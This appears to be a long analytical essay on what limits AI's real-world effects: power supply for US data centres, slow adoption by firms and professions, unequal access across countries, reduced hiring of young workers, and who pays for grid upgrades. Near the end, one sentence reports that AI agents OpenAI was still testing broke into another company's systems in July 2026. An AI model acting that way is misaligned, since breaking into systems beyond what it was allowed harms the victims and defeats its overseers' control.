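Epoch AI tests whether the United States could supply 100 GW for AI by 2030, which is above its expected range of 30 to 80 GW. It considers three main sources:

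- **Gas.** GE Vernova and Siemens plan to build more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030. Grid planners count on about 80% of gas capacity at peak demand, and American customers provided 20% to 40% of the manufacturers' revenue. If those shares hold, the two companies would add roughly 30 to 65 GW of dependable power for all American users, including those that have nothing to do with AI.
- **Solar power and batteries.** At the 2024 pace, the United States would install 200 GW of solar panels in five years. Epoch AI divides this by five to allow for nights and clouds, which leaves 40 GW. Batteries can carry some of the daytime output into the evening, and the country added about 20 GW of them in a year.
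- **Flexible demand.** The grid has spare capacity except at peak times. One study that Epoch AI cites estimates that it could supply 76 GW of new data centres if they cut their annual electricity use by just 0.25%, through partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. With a 1% cut, the figure is 126 GW.

Gas and solar together come to about 70 to 105 GW, but data centres won't get all of it. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* suggests they may absorb nearly half of the new capacity planned in the United States. That share would be 35 to 50 GW, which is enough for the lower part of Epoch AI's expected range but at most half of the 100 GW. The reply therefore depends heavily on flexible demand.

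Flexible demand is promising but unproven at this scale. Google has agreed to reduce its use at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee, and data centre operators can move some inference to regions with spare power. But PJM, the largest American grid operator, met strong opposition when it proposed cutting off data centres in emergencies. Epoch AI itself worries that the estimates may be too optimistic. Advisers to the US energy secretary concluded that flexible use does not remove the need for dependable supply, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*.

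Companies can also build elsewhere, though so far they have mostly stayed near cities. Of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026).

Epoch AI concludes that power shortages will add months, not years, to construction times. That is credible for rich companies willing to use several of these methods at once, but less so for a company that needs an ordinary grid connection or orders its turbines last.

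### What takes time at any price

A large gas turbine ordered now would arrive around the end of 2031. A company may get one sooner by paying more to take another customer's place, but this does not increase the number of turbines. Making more turbines requires new factories, and *The IEA Weighs in* describes manufacturers as cautious about building them. Their caution is reasonable, because a factory built for the AI boom could stand idle if the boom ended.

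Smaller turbines arrive sooner but don't solve the problem for the whole industry. A data centre without a grid connection needs spare generators in case some fail. The IEA estimates that developers therefore have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses. American companies have proposed or started 47 GW of on-site gas projects. The IEA finds that only about a fifth of such projects have begun clearing land or building, and expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030.

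Transmission lines and grid studies also take years, but a company can often get a data centre running before the utility finishes its upgrades by buying batteries or on-site generators, or by promising to use less power at peak times. Money helps least when a government has decided to stop construction. The Texas pause applied to everyone in the queue, whatever they were willing to pay, and the state also stopped issuing permits, which blocked the obvious alternative.

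A fixed delay in opening data centres reduces the computing power available at any given date but doesn't change how fast it grows. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and every new data centre opens six months late, the world has 37% less of it at any given date. Growth slows only if the delays keep getting longer. Estimated waits for large turbines rose from three or four years to five between late 2025 and spring 2026, which suggests that some delays are.

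Delays will probably lengthen further if chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the world would have about 39 times as much AI computing power at the end of 2029 as at the end of 2025. AI data centres had a capacity of roughly 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and would need about 305 GW four years later even if chips became 40% more efficient every year. That is 2.8 times the average draw the IEA expects from all the world's data centres in 2030. If half of that capacity were in the United States, the country would need about 150 GW for AI, well above the 100 GW in Epoch AI's test.

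Growth will have to slow before then, and the reason may be a shortage of money rather than electricity, since buying chips on that scale would cost trillions of dollars a year. The IEA's projection corresponds to much slower growth. If electricity use by AI data centres triples in five years and chips become 40% more efficient each year, computing power grows about 1.7-fold a year. A forecaster who expects growth to stay at 2.5-fold until 2030 should be able to explain where the other 200 GW or more of electricity will come from.

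## How fast do organisations, professions and regulators take up a new capability?

Individuals try a new AI tool within months. Firms usually need years to rearrange their work around it, and in fields where a mistake can kill somebody, the delay can reach 15 years or more. More chips or electricity would do little to shorten these delays. Forecasters disagree about how long the delays will last for AI, partly because they measure adoption in different ways.

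### The argument for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, explain why they expect long delays in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). By "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They divide the path from research to social effects into four stages:

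- **Invention** is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation** turns those methods into products and applications.
- **Adoption** is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product.
- **Diffusion** is the wider process by which adoption spreads, which may require new laws, social norms and forms of organisation.

A capability curve covers only the first stage, and each later stage has its own limit on speed. Products need much more than a model. Social media recommendation systems, for example, run on machine learning, but the code developers write around the models can reach about a million lines. Organisations also depend on unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to learn how each industry, and sometimes each company, works by trying things out there.

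Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it used information that would come too late to help a real patient.

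Narayanan and Kapoor also list about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as assessing insurance risk or the risk that a child will suffer abuse. Most rely on simple, decades-old methods, and the pair conclude that AI use in these fields lags decades behind what is technically available. Some of this gap may not be a delay, since an agency has little reason to switch to a complex model that predicts a person's future hardly better than a simple one.

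In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduce their earlier argument to the claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They concede that this may sound almost tautological. Their forecast doesn't assume that AI progress will stall, so they think a disappointing new model shouldn't count for their view, nor a breakthrough against it.

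Data on use can support or undermine the claim that deployment will take decades more directly than the claim that deployment comes between capability and most effects. In a 2026 interview, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected "decades, not months or years". The delays protect less against misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in their newsletter, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

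### Which parts are predictions and which are recommendations?

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", which makes it harder to use as a forecast. They predict that economic effects will be gradual, that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and that more and more human work will consist of directing and supervising AI systems.

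"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments make society more resilient, regulate how people use AI in particular sectors, and reject attempts to restrict powerful models to a few companies. It also recommends that governments speed up useful adoption by paying for training, opening public data and settling legal uncertainty. A US law of 2000 helped online commerce by making electronic signatures legally valid, and drone use grew rapidly after regulators set clear rules in 2016.

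Some of their sentences both predict and recommend. They write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" allow a rapid expansion of experiments on people and organisations for the sake of AI development. Somebody can agree that societies should not allow this and still expect a government that fears falling behind a rival to do so. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that both men reviewed in draft, reduces the essay to a prediction that no fast route exists to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice to keep people in control even when removing them would be tempting.

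A forecaster should estimate the chance of that choice separately, because it becomes more tempting as models become more reliable. If governments followed the recommendations on training, data and legal clarity, AI would spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example comes from the economist Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the productivity benefits of electricity took about 40 years to appear fully in American statistics. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half around 1920.

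In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Managers had to place machines where the shafts could reach them, and often spread the work over several floors to keep the shafts short. The whole system had to turn even if only a few machines were working.

Many factory owners who switched to electricity put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. They gained little, because everybody still worked the same way. The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own small motor. They could then place machines in the order of production, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Workers had more autonomy in the new factories, so owners also had to change how they hired and trained people.

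A software team whose model drafts more changes than its engineers can review is like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old shafts. But the comparison may exaggerate AI's delay. Electrification was slow partly because working factories were expensive to abandon, so owners waited for old buildings to wear out. A law firm can change how it checks documents without rebuilding its offices. Organisations adopting AI should still need time to work out how to reorganise, just as managers across many industries had to experiment to discover better factory layouts.

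### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Reorganising takes work, and national accounts mostly omit what that work produces. Measured productivity therefore first dips and then rises above its starting point, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the "productivity J-curve" in their 2021 paper of that name.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees and produces 100 units a year. It adopts AI and asks ten employees to spend a year redesigning procedures, cleaning up data and training colleagues. The firm now produces 90 units with the same 100 people, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten employees' work is valuable, but it isn't counted as output. If the redesigned firm then makes 115 units a year, measured productivity rises by 28%, which overstates the improvement because part of the gain is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment. Compared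 with the year before the firm adopted AI, productivity is 15% higher.

When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Sarma and colleagues cite the J-curve as one possible cause of a long delay between capability and economic transformation.

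The J-curve also makes it easy to excuse weak productivity figures, which could mean that a firm is investing in a better way of working or that it has bought a tool of little use. Before treating low productivity as a sign of a coming boom, a forecaster needs evidence that firms are redesigning work, such as spending on training and process changes.

### What do surveys of firms and workers show?

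Adoption figures vary widely because survey questions differ. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In late 2025 it widened the question to cover any business function, which produced a much higher figure, so the two series cannot be joined into one trend. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis gives results for an unchanged question in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

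In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey asks companies about deeper use of AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. They then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

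| Survey | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18%, then 22% eight months later |
| McKinsey | Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling AI agents | 27% in 2025, 40% in 2026 |
| McKinsey | Firms that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37%, flat over the year |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Working time that chatbots saved their users | about 3% on average |

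A firm can answer yes to the Census question if just one employee drafts an advertisement with a chatbot, yet only 22% of firms said yes. That share rose by about a fifth in eight months, while a time horizon that doubles every four months would quadruple. Most of the firms counted are small, and large employers use AI more, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably higher.

McKinsey's 2025 survey counted a firm as scaling agents if it was expanding their use in at least one business function, which is a lower bar than the term suggests. The profit question is more useful for forecasting economic effects, but it measures only whether AI had any effect, so the share could stay at 37% while the firms that benefit gain more each year. McKinsey's respondents also aren't representative of all firms, whereas the Census Bureau's sample is designed to be.

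Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. This is unusually precise evidence that widespread chatbot use can leave pay and hours almost unchanged. But their surveys date from late 2023 and late 2024, before coding agents became common, and pay may react slowly where collective agreements set much of it. The 3% time saving they found is also a poor estimate of what today's agents save.

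### Driverless cars

In 2005, a car built at Stanford University drove itself along a 132-mile desert course and won a race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 15 years after the race. Chess programs improved much faster over a similar period. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed only hours of play against itself to surpass every human player.

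Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to how the two systems learn. Better driving software lets a company drive in harder conditions, which produces better data and then better software. AlphaZero repeated a similar loop millions of times at no risk to anyone, but a car company has to do so on public roads, and in each round it can expand its driving only as far as safety allows.

A calculation from 2016 by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of RAND, shows how slow this can be. If a driverless fleet has had no fatal crash, the number of miles it needs for 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below r is

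miles = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to provide evidence that it is as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. A better model does not reduce the number of miles. A larger fleet reduces the time, but regulators and the public may not accept one without the evidence. Companies can partly avoid the problem by measuring more frequent events, such as injuries, which provide evidence sooner.

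Regulators also controlled the pace directly. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deploying cars commercially, and another agency decides whether companies can charge passengers. In August 2023 that agency let Waymo and its competitor Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and the state suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the following year.

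Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safer self-driving car companies succeeded because they were safer. They contrast Waymo with Cruise, with Uber, which sold its self-driving unit, and with Tesla, which faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. The Cruise case supports their view, but four companies are too few to separate the effect of safety from that of other advantages, such as Waymo's funding from its parent, Alphabet.

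Growth was much faster once the service worked. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in spring 2024 and 250,000 a year later. In November 2025 it opened freeway trips to the public in three of its markets, and by February 2026 it provided over 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Extrapolating from the 2005 race would have led a forecaster to expect driverless taxis far too early, and a forecast based on the slow years before 2023 would have missed the fivefold growth that followed.

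Few uses of AI face all the obstacles that driving does. A programmer can test code before anyone depends on it and undo most mistakes, but a car can't undo a bad turn at a junction. The 15-year delay is therefore a reasonable comparison for robots in public places or automated medical decisions, but a poor one for office software.

### Professions

Most professional work falls between driving and office software in how fast it adopts AI, and tasks within one profession can differ as much as whole professions do. In an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, a majority of American doctors reported using AI, but that includes doctors who only have software transcribe their dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage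 doctors from handing the decision itself to AI.

Lawyers show how a profession can use AI heavily without passing much benefit on to clients. In a report discussed on a podcast from the legal site Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues, 2026), Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the structure of the legal profession will prevent dramatic cost savings in the near future. One reason is that opposing sides compete. If both sides of a lawsuit can draft arguments at half the cost, each may file twice as many, so their clients pay as much as before and the judge has more to read.

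Some institutions change so slowly that no pattern of adoption is visible. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Modernising the system requires many parties to act together, so the delay is much harder to predict than the time an individual needs to learn a tool.

### The case for fast diffusion

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly. *Lab vs. Life* suggests two arguments that supporters of fast timelines could make. The first is that people had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies, but a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt itself to the job. The second is that cautious organisations may not be able to slow adoption, because start-ups or lightly regulated countries could adopt AI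 first and take their business, much as Uber grew despite ignoring taxi laws.

AI is also easier to deliver than electricity or the internet was. A factory owner in 1900 needed wiring and motors, and a household that wanted the internet in the 1990s needed an expensive computer. A new AI model reaches hundreds of millions of people through devices and networks they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only "slightly faster", because changing habits and organisations takes much longer than getting access.

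ChatGPT's rise to 100 million users in two months is the most popular evidence of fast adoption. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* points out that Instagram and Netflix took years longer. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the usual comparisons are unfair. Social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and required a subscription. Threads, Meta's social network, also grew extremely fast at first and then disappointed.

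They add that ChatGPT took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, which suggested that growth was slowing because the curious had all tried it. Later growth has weakened that part of the argument. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, far more than early curiosity can explain.

Revenue is better evidence of uptake than the number of users, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't use. Epoch AI found that the major AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release. More recently, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from less than $9 billion in November 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to an August 2026 Reuters report that cited one source.

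A sevenfold increase in revenue in eight months is hard to reconcile with organisations barely using the technology, but revenue can rise because a few customers use far more, without many new ones joining. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose far faster than the number of merged code changes. Anthropic's sales to that company were a good measure of how heavily its developers used AI, but greatly overstated the growth in their output.

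### Do user counts measure depth of use?

User counts are a poor measure of diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. A survey they cite, by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Treating the 40% as the share of work hours that AI assisted would overstate that share by a factor of at least 11. If AI saved a quarter of the time in each assisted hour, it raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%.

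The survey's comparison with personal computers has the same problem. It puts PC adoption at 20% of adults three years after the first mass-market model, compared with 40% for generative AI after two years. But PCs were expensive, and someone who bought one probably used it more than someone who opens a free chatbot once a month.

People can also have access to a capability for a long time without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as evidence of slow diffusion, but they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so that users no longer had to pick it from a menu. Some delays that look like stubborn habits are caused by faults in the product, and a single release can remove them.

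The share of working time that involves AI is a better measure than users or revenue. In a follow-up for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Bick and his colleagues estimated it at 4.1% in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would double about every 19 months and approach half of all working time around 2030. That projection rests on only two survey results, and growth would slow as the easiest uses ran out. Still, the figures suggest that AI use will spread over years, more slowly than capabilities improve but faster than electric motors spread. Electric motors supplied half of factory power before most of the productivity gains arrived, so even a high share of working hours would not show that firms had reorganised.

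## Who gets access, who gains and who pays?

A capability curve shows only the best model's performance at each date, so a forecaster can't learn from it who can use AI, who earns more because of it, or who pays for the power lines.

A forecast can be right about the average gain from AI without showing who gains. Suppose an office has five junior employees each earning $40,000 and five senior ones each earning $80,000, and AI raises total pay by 10%. The table shows two ways that could happen.

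| | Junior pay | Senior pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $40,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| AI helps beginners catch up | $56,000 | $76,000 | $66,000 |
| AI does the beginners' work | $36,000 | $96,000 | $66,000 |

In one plausible outcome, senior staff earn 1.4 times as much as juniors, and in another they earn 2.7 times as much. In experiments, novices often gain the most from AI on individual tasks, but recent hiring data suggest that some firms now want fewer of them.

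### Where the chips are and where the users are

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examine how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, and the nationalities of the companies that own the data centres and designed the chips. They studied nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres). Only 132 of the regions had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, 24 of which had the hardware to train models.

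The count covers only public clouds, so it misses data centres that AI companies build for themselves. It also gives a small region the same weight as a huge one. Even so, most countries have no AI cloud region. In some of the countries that have one, a foreign company owns the data centre and the chips come from abroad, so access depends partly on another government's export rules.

People can use AI without chips in their own country by connecting to a data centre abroad. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* estimates that 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates had used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%, although American companies build many of the most capable models.

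The same estimates put AI use at 27.5% in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 15.4% in the Global South. The world average was 17.8%, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025, as IT-Online reports. These shares imply that about a fifth of working-age people live in the North, so roughly 70% of AI users must already live in the South, although people there are less likely to use it.

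The gap in AI adoption between the Global North and South has widened in percentage points but barely changed as a ratio. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* found that adoption had grown nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South, reaching 24.7% in the North. Judging from the world average at the time, adoption in the South was about 14%. By early 2026, the gap had grown from between 10 and 11 percentage points to about 12, and the ratio of North to South adoption had risen from about 1.7 to 1.8.

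Income explains only part of the difference. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection and a computer or phone. It also finds lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Better models can help with the language barrier. Use grew quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in early 2026, and Microsoft attributes this partly to models getting better at Asian languages.

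Microsoft sells AI products, and its figures count everyone who has used AI, however little. So rich and poor countries could differ much more in how much work AI does than in how many people use it.

### Models that most people cannot use

Some capabilities exist for months before the public can use them. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, then its new flagship model, to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic had already restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. That was the last model METR added to its time-horizon chart, the best-known capability curve, but most people who saw the chart could not try the model.

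Such a restriction matters more for some forecasts than for others. It hardly affects a forecast about office work, because accountants don't need Astra to break into computer networks. For a forecast about computer security, who has access matters more than the model's score. A bank that can use the strongest model to find flaws in its own software has an advantage over a small hospital that cannot.

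An organisation's own rules can block access to a model, just as a developer's restrictions can. Jeffrey Wu, an investor writing in Arab News, points out that security rules require many large banks to run software on their own premises, disconnected from outside networks, so they can't use a model offered only through the cloud. Wu thinks health systems face similar limits and governments even stricter ones. He gives no figures for how many organisations this affects. Cloud companies also have a strong incentive to offer versions that satisfy the rules.

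### A 19% gap for young workers

The best-known evidence on who loses from AI is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They analysed records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, an estimate of how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks, and tracked employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

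Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. It measures the difference between the two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

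Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the gap among young workers is barely visible in the totals. Firms mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly does the task, but not in those where it mostly assists a person. In the second group, employment rose slightly for workers over 40. They separated the two groups using Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies what people ask Claude to do. The findings fit the idea that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books more easily than knowledge they gain from experience.

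### Is AI the cause?

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work is a better explanation. A manager who rarely sees a new graduate finds it harder to supervise and train her, so experienced people become more attractive to hire. The jobs people can do from home are largely those AI can help with (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77), so it is easy to mistake one effect for the other.

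The data covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. In a model that included both, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually offered more remote work in 2021–2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

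Other evidence supports this. The New York Fed found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). In the same article, Harvard economist David Deming notes that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, although they are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

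Brynjolfsson and his colleagues have a partial answer on timing. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and by November 2022 their relative employment had only fallen back to its 2018–2019 level. It then fell by about 18 more percentage points. The end of the boom can't explain the later fall, but a lasting shift to remote work might.

They also applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share of hires. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, one by age and the other largely by position, so neither result refutes the other.

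Education is a bigger problem for the 19% figure. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated gap from 18 percentage points to 9, or from 19 to 6 in a second sample. With controls for education, interest rates and remote work together, the estimate is about 5 points, and its uncertainty range includes both zero and the full gap. The controls may remove some of AI's real effect, since AI is good at what people learn in formal education, but how much they remove can't be determined from these data.

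The gap is also smaller outside ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, where it was not statistically significant. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services. A forecaster could reasonably apply the payroll figures to those industries but not to the whole economy.

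### An experiment with contract dates

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) separates the effects of AI from those of remote work. It studies 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub when the company launched GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for businesses in January 2023. Large firms usually buy such tools when their contract comes up for review, because their lawyers and security staff are already involved. The review dates were set before Copilot existed, so the timing of a firm's review should have been unrelated to its hiring plans.

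A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for review, and it hired fewer technical workers. If Copilot caused the whole difference in hiring, adoption cut technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39, among firms that adopted because of the review. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Hiring of experienced engineers did not fall, and new recruits had more experience and more advanced degrees.

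There was no comparable change for accountants at the same firms, or in technical hiring before Copilot's launch, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation. Remote work is also unlikely, because its spread would have had to match the timing of GitHub's contracts. One of the two researchers works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but a finding that its product reduces junior hiring is not good publicity for the company.

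The study partly supports the sceptics. Raymond and Dillon estimate that at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 came from a contraction across the whole occupation that was unrelated to Copilot. Firms that never adopted Copilot also cut monthly hiring, from 2.7% of staff to 1.8%. So AI has probably reduced junior coding jobs at large firms, but it is not the only reason they are scarce.

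Even the large percentage fall in hiring is hard to see in total employment. For an average firm of 8,000 people, 16 fewer hires a quarter is 0.2% of the workforce. Raymond and Dillon found no change in the number of technical staff within a year. People these firms did not hire may have found jobs elsewhere. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions, so the effect of today's agents could be larger.

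The European evidence is mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports two studies from autumn 2026. The German ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 14% since late 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across all 27 member states. New hires as a share of employment fell by about 11% among young people between 2022 and 2025, and by about 13% among people aged 30 to 49. Eurofound counts people up to age 29 as young, which could hide a decline among the youngest.

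If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, part of the harm will come much later, because today's juniors would become the experienced engineers of the 2030s. Each firm has an incentive to let other firms train them.

### Who pays for the power lines?

People who live near a data centre share its costs, although most of its users live elsewhere. Residents' electricity bills could rise or fall, depending mainly on whether the local grid has spare capacity.

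Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power lines and other fixed costs and sells 10 TWh, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data centre then adds 2 TWh of demand. If the existing lines can carry it, the same $1 billion is spread over 12 TWh and the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on new lines and plants, the charge rises to 11.7 cents for everyone. Regulators can protect households from that increase only by making the data centre pay for the extra equipment, even if it closes early.

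Both outcomes have happened in the United States. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew faster. This is to be expected while grids still have spare capacity.

When generating capacity runs short, data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, holds auctions in which power plants commit to be available at peak times, and customers pay the cost through their bills. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year from June 2025. If households paid 40% of that, roughly their share of electricity use, a typical household in the region of 67 million people would pay about $12 more a month. This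 rough estimate leaves out what data centres contribute in local taxes.

The higher charges began after Wiser and colleagues' data end, so the two findings don't conflict. The PJM figure is a better guide to regions where data centres are growing faster than the grid, while the earlier pattern is a better guide to regions with plenty of idle capacity. Data centres can also harm nearby residents in ways that don't appear on their bills. A site that burns gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection pollutes the local air, and cooling can use a lot of water where water is scarce.

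### Do falling prices and open models spread the benefits?

The main counterargument is that unequal access is temporary. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls at least ninefold a year. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. One of these, Kimi K2.6, was about seven months behind OpenAI's best public model and much cheaper.

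The reply is strong for people who are already online. A $20 monthly subscription costs 0.3% of an annual income of $80,000 but 12% of an annual income of $2,000. If the price of the same service fell ninefold in a year, it would cost 1.3% of the lower income. Companies may keep the price at $20 and offer a better model, but then competitors can sell last year's performance for less. Open models also help the banks that Wu describes, because a bank can run one on its own premises.

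Cheap models are much less useful to people without reliable electricity or an internet connection. Running a published model also takes hardware. Kimi requires far more memory than a phone or an ordinary laptop has, so most people will still rent access from a company with a data centre. A country that wants independence from foreign providers needs chips and power as well as the model file.

Because of open models, restrictions on a capability may only delay access to it. But the seven-month gap is an average across many benchmarks, and it could be longer or shorter for a particular skill, such as finding security flaws.

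Lower prices can even increase young workers' losses. A graduate looking for work can more easily afford a cheaper AI tool, but so can the employer deciding whether to hire her. In the firms that Raymond and Dillon studied, most technical staff received the tool once their firm adopted it, and junior hiring still fell. Cheaper AI doesn't lower electricity bills for people living near data centres either, because people tend to use more AI when its price falls. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, remote work had already split junior jobs into routine digital tasks, which made them easier to automate. If that is right, remote work and AI are partly a single cause of young workers' losses, and the pressure on beginners will grow as AI gets cheaper.

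## Could AI remove its own bottlenecks, or do harm before it is widely used?

AI already speeds up AI research, but probably not by enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. There is much less evidence that it speeds up building factories or reorganising firms. But some harms don't require new factories or reorganised firms. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems.

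The two best replies to people who object to forecasting from capability curves concern bottlenecks such as chip shortages, electricity shortages and slow organisational change. First, these bottlenecks are a good guide to the future only if AI can't relieve them. Second, they offer little protection if a model can do serious damage before anyone outside its developer has used it.

### How AI research could feed on itself

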